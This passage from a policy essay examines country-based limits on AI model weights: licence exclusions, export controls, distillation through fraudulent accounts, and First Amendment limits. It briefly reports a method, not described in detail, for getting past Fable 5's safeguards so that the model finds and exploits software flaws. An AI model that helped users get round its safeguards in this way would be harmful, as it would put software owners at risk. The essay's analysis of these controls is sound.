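Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that developers lost two days to finding a way round the block and then carried on. That is plausible, but their estimate for the later days is compatible with anything from a fall of more than 40% to a rise of about 20%, so the recovery may have been partial. Overall activity on GitHub didn't measurably change even at the start, and users with no listed organisation showed no effect. Some developers may have switched tools, since *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that the ban didn't affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a smaller drop of 8.7% in Italian developers' productivity immediately after the ban. It also found that searches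 for VPNs returned to normal once the ban ended, which suggests the ban had caused the rise.

Those individuals got round a block for their own convenience, but Anthropic's reports from 2026 describe companies doing it on an industrial scale. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of evading its regional restrictions and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They mostly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

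On June 10, Anthropic wrote to senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used roughly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (ChinaTechNews, *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic blamed Alibaba's Qwen lab in the letter (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July. One network that Moonshot used had 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where a geofence against China would not have blocked them.

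One barred user also passed access to another. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. If Anthropic is right, the kind of user its rules aim to exclude was getting answers from Claude without knowing it.

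None of the three labs Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic supports export controls that would hurt the companies it accuses. But US agencies including the National Security Agency also accused six Chinese firms of the same practice on September 8, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The article adds that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic's count covers only the evasion it noticed, so the true figure is probably higher.

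Country restrictions are easier to evade on downloaded weights than on a hosted model. Alibaba had to maintain thousands of accounts for months to extract part of what Claude can do, and every exchange gave Anthropic another chance to detect it. Someone who evades the restriction on an open-weight model only has to do so once to get the whole model.

### What a leaky barrier can still do

Defenders of country limits can accept all this and still think a barrier is worthwhile. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that bans rarely eliminate copying but can make it troublesome enough to put off casual users. The Italian data fit this, at least for the first two days. With weights, though, the casual users are mostly students, hobbyists and small firms. The Beijing institute, which the lab most wants to stop, has staff, money and a reason to persist, so the barrier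 hinders it least.

Delay is a better argument for restricting downloads by country, if the delay is long enough to matter. LLaMA's access restrictions lasted about a week before the weights leaked. A week could help a lab that was using the time to warn software maintainers about flaws the model could find, but it would do very little to hinder an institute that can download a comparable Chinese model in the meantime.

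Barriers also produce evidence, and on this point Anthropic's experience supports those who defend restrictions. Its rules gave it a reason to look for violators and grounds to accuse them. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. Governments can act on findings like these. An open lab would collect far less, perhaps one address, one form and one time of download. That might identify a careless applicant, but it wouldn't show who received the file next.

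The case for limiting downloads by country is strongest when the group of recipients is small. If each of 20 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, a lab has about a 90% chance of keeping it contained, and it can interview all 20. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This is only suggestive, because those models are hosted and the Chinese labs had easier targets in the models on general sale. A rival might also try much harder to get a file that contained the whole model. Vetting can still plausibly work at this scale, but the lab would no longer be making an open release.

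## What do licences that exclude countries or military users achieve?

Unlike a check on the download page, a licence can in principle apply to every later copy of a model, because the developer can require each recipient to pass the terms on. Meta and the Chinese internet company Tencent have both used licences to exclude whole regions, and both also ban military use. The regional exclusions seem designed to protect the developer from regulators, not to keep a model from an enemy, and the wording alone may be enough to provide that protection. The military bans restrain companies with legal departments but do very little to stop an army that is prepared to ignore them.

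### The country exclusions

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the rights to use and build on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies whose principal place of business is there. Scout and Maverick, the two models Meta released that April, are both multimodal, so these individuals and companies got no Llama 4 model to build on. They may still use products that others build with the models. The exclusion is easy to miss because Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a "worldwide" licence and includes the policy only by reference.

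Meta's restriction depends on where the user is domiciled. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may use the models even if its parent is European, but its European affiliates may not take part in development. Meta also lets a person who lives in the EU use the models at work for a company based elsewhere. An engineer living in Lyon could therefore work on Llama 4 for a firm in Boston but would have no right to run it for a personal project.

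Tencent (2025) restricts use by location instead. The licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 applies everywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The engineer from Lyon may therefore use the model on a trip to Tokyo. A designer visiting Lyon from Tokyo may not use it there and, because the ban extends to the model's outputs, on a literal reading may not even show a client there a picture made in Japan. Yet the licence also states that Tencent claims no rights in outputs. People who receive the model as part of a finished product are exempt from the rules on distribution, but not from the territorial limit.

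Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would keep its coming multimodal model out of the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) traced the complaint to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to Meta's plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had been under an order since June to pause that training. It didn't exclude the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is nearly identical, because it saw less uncertainty there. Axios also reported that Meta's problem was not with the EU's AI Act, which IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) later suggested as the motive.

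Tencent gives no reason in its licence for excluding the countries it does. It is unlikely to be trying to keep the model from adversaries, since a Chinese company with that aim would presumably have excluded the United States.

A licence clause that excludes Europeans can serve its purpose even if people ignore it. If a European regulator asks why Meta offered the model to Europeans, Meta can point to the clause and reply that it didn't, even if many Europeans have found a copy. The regulator might not accept that answer. A lab that wants to keep its weights from the military institute in Beijing, however, needs the institute to obey the licence.

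### Military bans and trade clauses

The military bans look more like attempts to deny militaries the use of the models. The Llama 4 policy forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with activities covered by American arms regulations. Tencent's policy forbids use "for military purposes". As written, both apply to every army in the world.

Meta has since made exceptions. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Llama was available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta then added Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).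 Meta said it would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

The Llama 4 policy came out between these announcements and doesn't mention any exception, so readers can't tell from it which armies may use the model. In practice, Meta had replaced a ban on military use with a condition about which state the user serves. This fits awkwardly with the EU exclusion, which applies to individuals and companies and doesn't obviously cover a government ministry. On the published terms, the French defence ministry may be free to work with Llama 4 when a French start-up is not.

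Both companies also require users to comply with applicable laws, "including trade compliance laws and regulations", and Meta had the same clause in its Llama 3.2 licence. The clause gives the developer contractual grounds to end the licence of someone who breaks export or sanctions law, but it names no country and creates no new export rule. Tencent goes further by allowing distribution only inside the territory its licence permits. An American lab that copied that restriction would risk losing the EAR's exclusion for published material.

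### What a developer would have to prove

To stop the Beijing institute from using Llama in a targeting system, Meta would first need a legal right that the institute has infringed. Copyright would be the best one because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the licence.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights probably have no copyright under American law. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Staff choose the data and the training method, but the US Copyright Office has found that giving similarly high-level instructions to an image generator doesn't make someone the author of the picture. The numbers are also functional, and copyright protects expression, not function. According to The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*,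 courts or legislators have yet to settle the question, and many organisations take the risk of assuming that weights are copyrightable.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* finds copyright in weights doubtful in the EU too, but argues that weights might qualify for the EU's separate protection of databases. The developer would have to show a substantial investment in collecting or arranging existing material, since the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count money spent on creating new material. Only makers based in the EU qualify for this protection, so the French company Mistral could perhaps use it against someone who broke its licence terms, but Meta and Tencent, which exclude Europeans, probably couldn't.

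The code released with a model is ordinary copyrighted software, but that does little to help a lab enforce its licence because a user can load the weights with a different program.

If a court did find copyright in weights, the country exclusions would be fairly strong, because Meta gives Europeans no permission to copy and any copy they made would infringe. The military ban might be weaker. American courts distinguish conditions on a copyright licence from promises by the user, and they could treat the ban as a promise, which a developer can enforce only under contract law. If there is no copyright, the country exclusions become the weaker of the two, because a developer in Lyon who gets Llama 4 from a friend needs no permission from Meta.

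That leaves contract, which binds only the people who enter into it. Under Meta's licence, a person agrees by clicking "I Accept" or merely by using the model, though the click is much better evidence of agreement. Suppose the Chinese doctoral student in Toronto accepts the terms, fine-tunes the model and posts the result under Apache 2.0. The institute downloads that version and never sees Meta's terms. Meta may have a claim against the student for failing to pass them on, but the institute made no promise to Meta. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, even when they shouldn't.

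A signed agreement might not be enough either, because American copyright law overrides some contracts that would recreate copyright over material Congress left free. In May 2024 a federal judge in California applied this principle in rejecting claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected and sold its public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most likely terms to be overridden. They think terms against harmful use have a better chance, since a court may see them as protecting the public instead of controlling copying. By that reasoning, a military ban is easier to defend than a country exclusion, which controls who may copy the model regardless of how they use it.

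### Finding a breach and a court

Meta also has to discover what the institute is doing, and a model running on the institute's own machines sends no data back to Meta. The Llama 4 policy provides an email address for reporting violations, but this helps only if someone knows of a violation and chooses to report it. A company that sells an app is easier to catch, because the licence requires it to display the words "Built with Llama" and anyone can examine the product. Military users have less reason to publicise their use of Llama, although GZERO Media reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military published a paper about a chatbot they had built on Llama 2.

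If Meta had evidence of a breach, it would have to sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under its licence. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign states, including their armed forces, from being sued in American courts. The Act makes an exception for commercial activity, and Meta could argue that taking a software licence is commercial whatever the army does with the software. Even if Meta won, it would struggle to prove a financial loss on a model it gives away. It would also need property from which to collect damages, and the Act protects military property. A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a California order requiring the army to delete the model. Tencent has chosen the courts of Hong Kong, where suing the People's Liberation Army would be risky for any company.

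No developer seems to have gone to court to enforce its terms of use. Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had, and they repeated the point in the version they published in June 2025. They mention easier cases than one against a foreign army. The licences of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion generally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and many users do it anyway, but the developers haven't sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website owners over such images. Meta even gave up on its takedown requests over the leaked LLaMA as copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

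The websites that host models can act faster than a court because they needn't prove a licence breach to a judge before deleting a page. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, found that Hugging Face staff had cited the licence of an underlying project when they publicly explained a removal. But deleting a page doesn't affect copies that have already been downloaded, including any in China.

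### How well do terms survive?

The evidence on compliance concerns ordinary programmers, not armies. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python code that loaded Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes". They found 136,375 projects using 6,999 of these models, and compared each model's licence with the licence of the project. By their count, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's terms. Only 0.4% of the links preserved a licence written specially for AI models. Such licences often restrict how people may use the models.

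The headline figure probably overstates the problem. It depends on the researchers' own table of compatible licences, and using a table from the EU's licensing tool instead gave a breach rate of just 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably reply that the EU table misses the special terms in AI licences. More seriously, they infer a breach from the licence on the project's code. A programmer can publish permissively licensed code that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The programmer hasn't distributed Llama, and the person running the code may still have to accept Meta's terms. The study also didn't test whether anyone had broken a country or military clause.

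Licence terms also get lost between one model and the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive as people adapt a model, even where the original terms seem to forbid it. When the study ordered licences by which tended to replace which, seven of the eight that people most often moved away from were Llama licences, Gemma licences (Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models) or others that restrict use. The objection about code doesn't apply here, because the adapted model is a derivative of the weights.

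Developers often fail to meet even the light obligations of permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. When a model did come with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Developers who drop a copyright notice are unlikely to keep a list of excluded countries. Most of this looks like carelessness, since the 2025 study's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. For a lab that wants to exclude someone, carelessness is nearly as bad as defiance, because the excluded party can receive the model with no sign that it once carried any conditions.

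Nobody seems to have published comparable figures on how many Europeans use Llama 4 despite the exclusion.

### Why these licences are not open source

The fifth criterion of the Open Source Definition bans discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth bans restrictions on use in a particular field of endeavour. The Llama 4 and Hunyuan licences fail the fifth by excluding people in certain places and the sixth by banning military use. Under the Open Source Initiative's notes to the fifth criterion, a licence may include a reminder about export controls but may not incorporate them. Trade-compliance clauses probably fail that test too, since they make obeying export law a term of the licence.

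The rule has a practical purpose as well as a moral one. Developers build software from many components by different authors. If one author excluded the EU, a second excluded the United States and a third excluded China, hardly anyone could lawfully use the combination. Open source works because people can combine components without checking who is allowed to have each one, so even a single lab's exclusion can do harm.

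Meta has nevertheless called Llama open source, which the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises as "open washing". TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports, though, that the digital ministers of the G7 countries have rejected a simple division of AI models into open and closed. A lab could reasonably decide that keeping a model from an army matters more than meeting the definition of open source, provided it stops calling the model open source.

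### Whom the terms do bind

Defenders of these licences can fairly reply to the evidence on enforcement that large organisations often follow terms nobody has tested in court. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, treats the licence as the first legal issue for many organisations considering an open-weight model. Microsoft's cloud catalogue repeats the EU exclusion to customers on its page for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, and the security company CrowdStrike reproduces the Llama 3.1 licence in its product notices. Such firms answer to customers and auditors, have reputations to protect, and may later need the developer's cooperation on something else.

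The same is true of the Chinese-owned software company in Singapore. If Meta's licence excluded companies with Chinese owners, the Singapore company's lawyers would probably tell it to choose another model, and a customer might ask whether it had done so. The company might not lose much by switching, because Qwen is available on permissive terms.

Defence contractors also pay attention to licences. In 2024 Meta announced an exception for American agencies and their contractors to its policy prohibiting military use, which TechRadar described as a significant change. The exception would have been unnecessary if they had felt free to ignore the policy. The ban therefore appears to have had some effect on Lockheed Martin but none on the Chinese researchers who built a military chatbot without asking. That is a partial success for a lab that objects to all military work, but until Meta made the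 exception, the ban was counterproductive for a lab that wants to give its own country an advantage.

A university group may also use a ban to say publicly that it doesn't want its work used in weapons, even if it can't stop a determined army. Its members can then turn down a contractor without arguing the case each time, and the contractor will find it harder to claim their approval. The objection is less convincing when a developer bans military use but exempts the armies of its own country and its allies. A lab that objects only to certain armies would do better to name them in the licence, although it would then have to defend the choice.

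## Can governments license the export of AI models?

Governments can require a licence before a company sends a model's weights to a particular customer abroad. In June 2026, the United States got two hosted models switched off within a day. But no government seems to have used an export licence to stop a lab from publishing weights. The United States and China have both drawn up controls on advanced models and made allowances for open releases. An American rule against publishing weights would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

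### The control on closed weights

The United States tried this in January 2025, when BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, but later abandoned it. The entry required a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and sorting the training data didn't.

BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to replace. Outsiders can often find a model's design in published papers or work it out themselves. But to train their own weights, they need thousands of advanced chips for several months, and BIS already restricted sales of those chips to China. Without the weights or the chips, a rival would have no easy way to obtain a comparable model.

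BIS based the threshold on computation because it considered computation a reasonable proxy for performance. Developers also budget operations before training begins, so an exporter would know early whether a model was likely to need a licence. BIS chose 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would be ineffective. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

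Computation becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as developers' methods change. BIS itself observed that closed labs had found ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. As these methods improved, increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold. BIS promised to consider better measures if any appeared.

BIS would refuse licences by default for most destinations, but it made exceptions for 18 allies and partners, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan. It was this strict because weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could be impossible to reverse. Companies based in the United States or the 18 partners could store weights in most other countries without applying for a licence if they met certain security conditions.

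The control also covered some foreign models. If a lab in Abu Dhabi had trained a closed model above the threshold on chips made with American technology, it would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The customer could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS put no new limits on hosted access.

### Why BIS left open weights out

Section 734.7 already excluded published material from the EAR, but BIS also defended the exclusion on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", because small research groups could study the models' safety, small companies could build specialised products such as translation apps, and governments could look for dangers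 themselves. BIS qualified these judgments with "for now" and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

The exclusion could have made it harder for a lab to share weights with a chosen recipient than to publish them. If an American lab had wanted to give the weights of a model above the threshold to a university hospital in Warsaw, it would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed against granting one because Poland wasn't among the 18 partners. If the lab had posted the weights on Hugging Face instead, it would have needed no licence, and both the hospital and the military institute in Beijing could have downloaded them.

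BIS could reasonably reply that a company that had spent heavily on a closed model wouldn't give it away just to avoid applying for a license. That is true of companies that make their money by selling access, but less true of an open lab, which was already going to give its model away and only had to decide whether to exclude anyone.

BIS also made an allowance for companies that train a published model further and keep the result private. The new weights came under control only if the extra training exceeded 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 6 × 10^25 operations, a quarter would be 1.5 × 10^25, so the company could use the fixed allowance of 2 × 10^25. If it took 4 × 10^26, the company could use up to 10^26. A hospital adapting a model to read X-rays would use far less than either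 amount.

Under 4E091, BIS did not control a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. This threshold changed as open models improved. BIS planned to judge capability by combining the results of widely used benchmarks. Exporters could classify their own models, ask BIS to do so, or rely on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

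If someone had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the rule would have stopped controlling every closed model trained with less than that, regardless of where the published model came from. A release by Alibaba or Moonshot could therefore have allowed OpenAI to export some of its closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. The rule thus accounted for foreign availability automatically, while export controls on other goods often do so only after exporters complain.

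The exemption had two weaknesses. First, a closed model with a lower average score than the best open model might still be much better at one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software, and a state could want it for that alone. Second, BIS described the exemption as covering all models less powerful than the best open one, but the rule compared models by the number of operations used to train them. If better methods cut the computation needed to match the open model from 3 × 10^26 operations to 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be controlled again. The open model would be no worse than before, so a thief would have no more reason to steal the closed one.

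BIS never had to resolve such problems. Exporters were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS promised a replacement, but the list still has no general entry for weights. There is therefore no record of licences granted or refused, and no evidence of whether the control would have kept a model from anyone.

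### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department tried a faster method. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters tell a single company that it needs a licence, without a new rule for the whole industry. According to Mayer Brown, this one required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

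The department was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could let users have the model find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic later attributed the discovery of this method to researchers at Amazon, MLex (2026) reported. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter itself gave no details of the concern.

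Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and disabled both models for all customers, explaining that it couldn't block only foreign persons at such short notice. It was better placed than almost any open lab to check nationality, because it ran the models on its own servers and already had some checks on its users. But an account with an American address and credit card may belong to a Canadian. To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship of its customers and of everyone who used the models at subscribing companies.

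It would also have had to keep the models from some of its own engineers. BIS had avoided this problem in 4E091 by exempting the staff of companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries. The June letter had no such exemption until the department added one two weeks later.

On June 26 a second letter lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. In effect, access now depended on which organisation a user worked for rather than on the user's nationality. Anthropic could then offer the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

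The department withdrew the whole directive on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. To keep Fable 5 from foreign nationals, the order had kept it from everyone for eighteen days. Access to Fable 5 returned gradually. Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to American organisations and planned to work with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

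The department had two legal grounds. One was its power to impose requirements on a single company when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but considers the legal reasoning much more doubtful.

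One difficulty is that Anthropic's customers receive only the models' answers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, BIS had advised that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and a court might infer that BIS didn't already have that power. The department had also used a provision about particular countries, such as China and Russia, to require a licence for people from every country.

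Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the directive. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the directive while the case was still pending. That left the company with much less to gain from the case, and the legal questions may stay unresolved until the department issues another directive.

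Officials can sometimes get a similar result without a letter. On June 26 another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. Mayer Brown links this to a June 2 executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing advanced models.

### Could a letter stop weights before publication?

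If the Commerce Department sent an American lab a letter restricting the release of a powerful model the lab was about to post, the text of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would favour the lab. The department's power over individual companies doesn't cover material that publication puts outside the regulations. On that reading, the lab would need a licence to send the unpublished weights to a partner in Singapore, but not to post them publicly.

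The department could reply that the weights are still unpublished on Friday and so still subject to the EAR. It could add that BIS's own definition of "published" can't limit what Congress allowed by statute in section 4817. This argument is untested. But in June the department disregarded its own published opinions on remote access, so a lab would be unwise to rely on it to follow BIS's 2016 guidance on publishing.

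A letter might also stop a release without mentioning publication. If the letter covered foreign staff, the lab would have to keep some of its engineers away from the weights and might be unable to finish testing the model or preparing the files. Most companies would probably obey and negotiate, as Anthropic did. Even if the lab won in court a year later, its model would be out of date by then.

The letter has to arrive before the model is posted. Officials may learn about a model early if its developer takes part in the voluntary arrangement, but they may not learn about a volunteer collective's model until it is posted. The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't change this because, according to Mayer Brown, it concerns remote access to items subject to the EAR.

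### China's draft catalogue

China takes a different approach to publication. It keeps a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an October 16 announcement by China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

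China's draft export controls would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 across all fields. Some of the proposed bans cover systems that few labs would publish anyway. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

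China's draft export controls would restrict ordinary large models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). At least one of the Chinese models that were monthly leaders in Hugging Face's summer survey was well below that size. Size may not be the only test, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at models near the top of the rankings.

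The ministries would exempt any technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. This protects the models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have already published, and it is realistic because nobody could recall them. The exemption doesn't cover the release of a new model, since the model isn't public until its developer releases it.

In a separate explanation covering new releases, the commerce ministry said that a company releasing AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, so it could in most cases export as soon as it had filed (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). These terms are generous, but an American lab that publishes its weights to everyone needs no permission. A Chinese lab with a restricted model would still have to apply, even though the government has promised to approve, and Beijing could use the same procedure to refuse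 licences if it later changed its policy.

China's rules for hosted models are the opposite of those in the June order to Anthropic. Chinese companies could keep offering restricted models to foreigners through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a model. They could also put lightweight versions on users' devices. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and it doesn't when a customer receives only answers. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though it might get one automatically if it owned the servers.

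AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the ministry's insistence that the draft targets no particular country. But according to 谢 and 黄, members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China has promoted, would get extra help with exports for joint projects. A Chinese lab's freedom to share a restricted model privately could therefore depend partly on whether the recipient's country is a member.

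A lab about to publish still faces several uncertainties. The ministry hasn't explained when it could refuse an "automatic" licence. It is also unclear how a general-purpose model would be classified if it were good both at finding flaws, which is on the restricted list, and at writing malicious code, which is on the banned list. An automatic licence would presumably not help with a banned technology. It may also be unclear whether a retrained version of an old open model counts as already public or as something new.

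One part of the plan has been in force since October 16. Exporters of the listed technologies must register before each export, giving the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. MOFCOM applies this rule to, among other things, giving foreigners permission to use Chinese technology. An open source licence gives that permission to everyone in the world, so, read literally, the rule might require a lab to register before publishing a new restricted model. But the lab couldn't name the recipient, and the form seems designed for ordinary deals between companies.

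The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. If they refused licences for the strongest open models, American restrictions by country would become more effective against some recipients. A military institute in Russia or Iran would lose a good Chinese substitute, but one in Beijing would not, because Chinese export law doesn't stop a Chinese lab from giving its model to a Chinese customer.

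### Would a licence to publish survive the First Amendment?

An American licence for publishing weights couldn't be limited to particular countries, and that matters to the courts. BIS can approve an ordinary shipment to Canada and refuse one to China, but people in any country can download weights that are posted publicly. If BIS refused a licence because of the institute in Beijing, it would also stop the lab from publishing the model to other Americans.

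The lab would argue that this is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken. American courts are very suspicious of such bans. In New York Times v. United States (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed national security was at stake. The encryption cases Bernstein and Junger also support treating computer code as speech.

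Weights are harder to defend as speech than the source code in those disputes. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. The government would argue that weights are the working parts of a machine, and that a lab could still publish its papers, methods and opinions. It might also borrow the argument from copyright law that an automated process sets the numbers, not a person.

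That argument is weaker under the First Amendment than it is in copyright law. A telephone directory can lack the originality that copyright requires, but a government that banned people from printing one would still have to justify the ban under the First Amendment. Researchers also study weights to find out how models work, and they publish altered versions to show what a change does. They use the weights as data, and people exchange ideas by publishing data.

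Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to restrict their export. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The order was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it, so the court applied a less demanding test. Under that test, the government must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. Keeping a tool for large cyberattacks from a hostile army would easily count as such an interest.

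Much would then depend on how Congress or BIS wrote the rule. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must decide quickly and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. The procedure for 4E091 would have fared badly on this test if BIS had applied it to publication, because BIS presumed that it should refuse most applications and the Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from the statute that ordinarily governs court review of agency decisions. Vagle's proposal to build free-speech protections into a licensing system would help.

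A rule that required a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than a set number of operations would probably fail in court. It would block many harmless models, and BIS's 2025 statement that publication did more good than harm would be evidence against it. A rule confined to models that had shown a serious and specific danger in testing, with a short deadline and quick access to a court, would have a fair chance of being upheld.

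Even then, the government would have to show that its refusal did some good. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to block an article in The Progressive magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A lab defending its right to publish would challenge the government to show what the institute in Beijing could do with the American model that it couldn't already do with the best Chinese model on Hugging Face.

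## What did export controls on cryptography achieve?

American export controls kept strong encryption out of most ordinary products for decades, at home and abroad, but they did not stop foreigners who wanted a published encryption program from getting it. During the 1990s, American programmers, universities and companies tried most of the conditions an open lab might now place on weights, including address checks, nationality questions, weaker foreign editions and licences that depended on the customer. For three years, the regulations specified what a geofence for encryption code had to do.

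### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its buyers were military, and the United States put it on the Munitions List, which the State Department administered. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, by Diffie and Landau (2005), a company needed approval for each export and had to name the final customer, which was difficult for firms that sold through resellers. Officials could refuse approval even if the customer could easily buy a similar product elsewhere. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since they worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with foreign customers.

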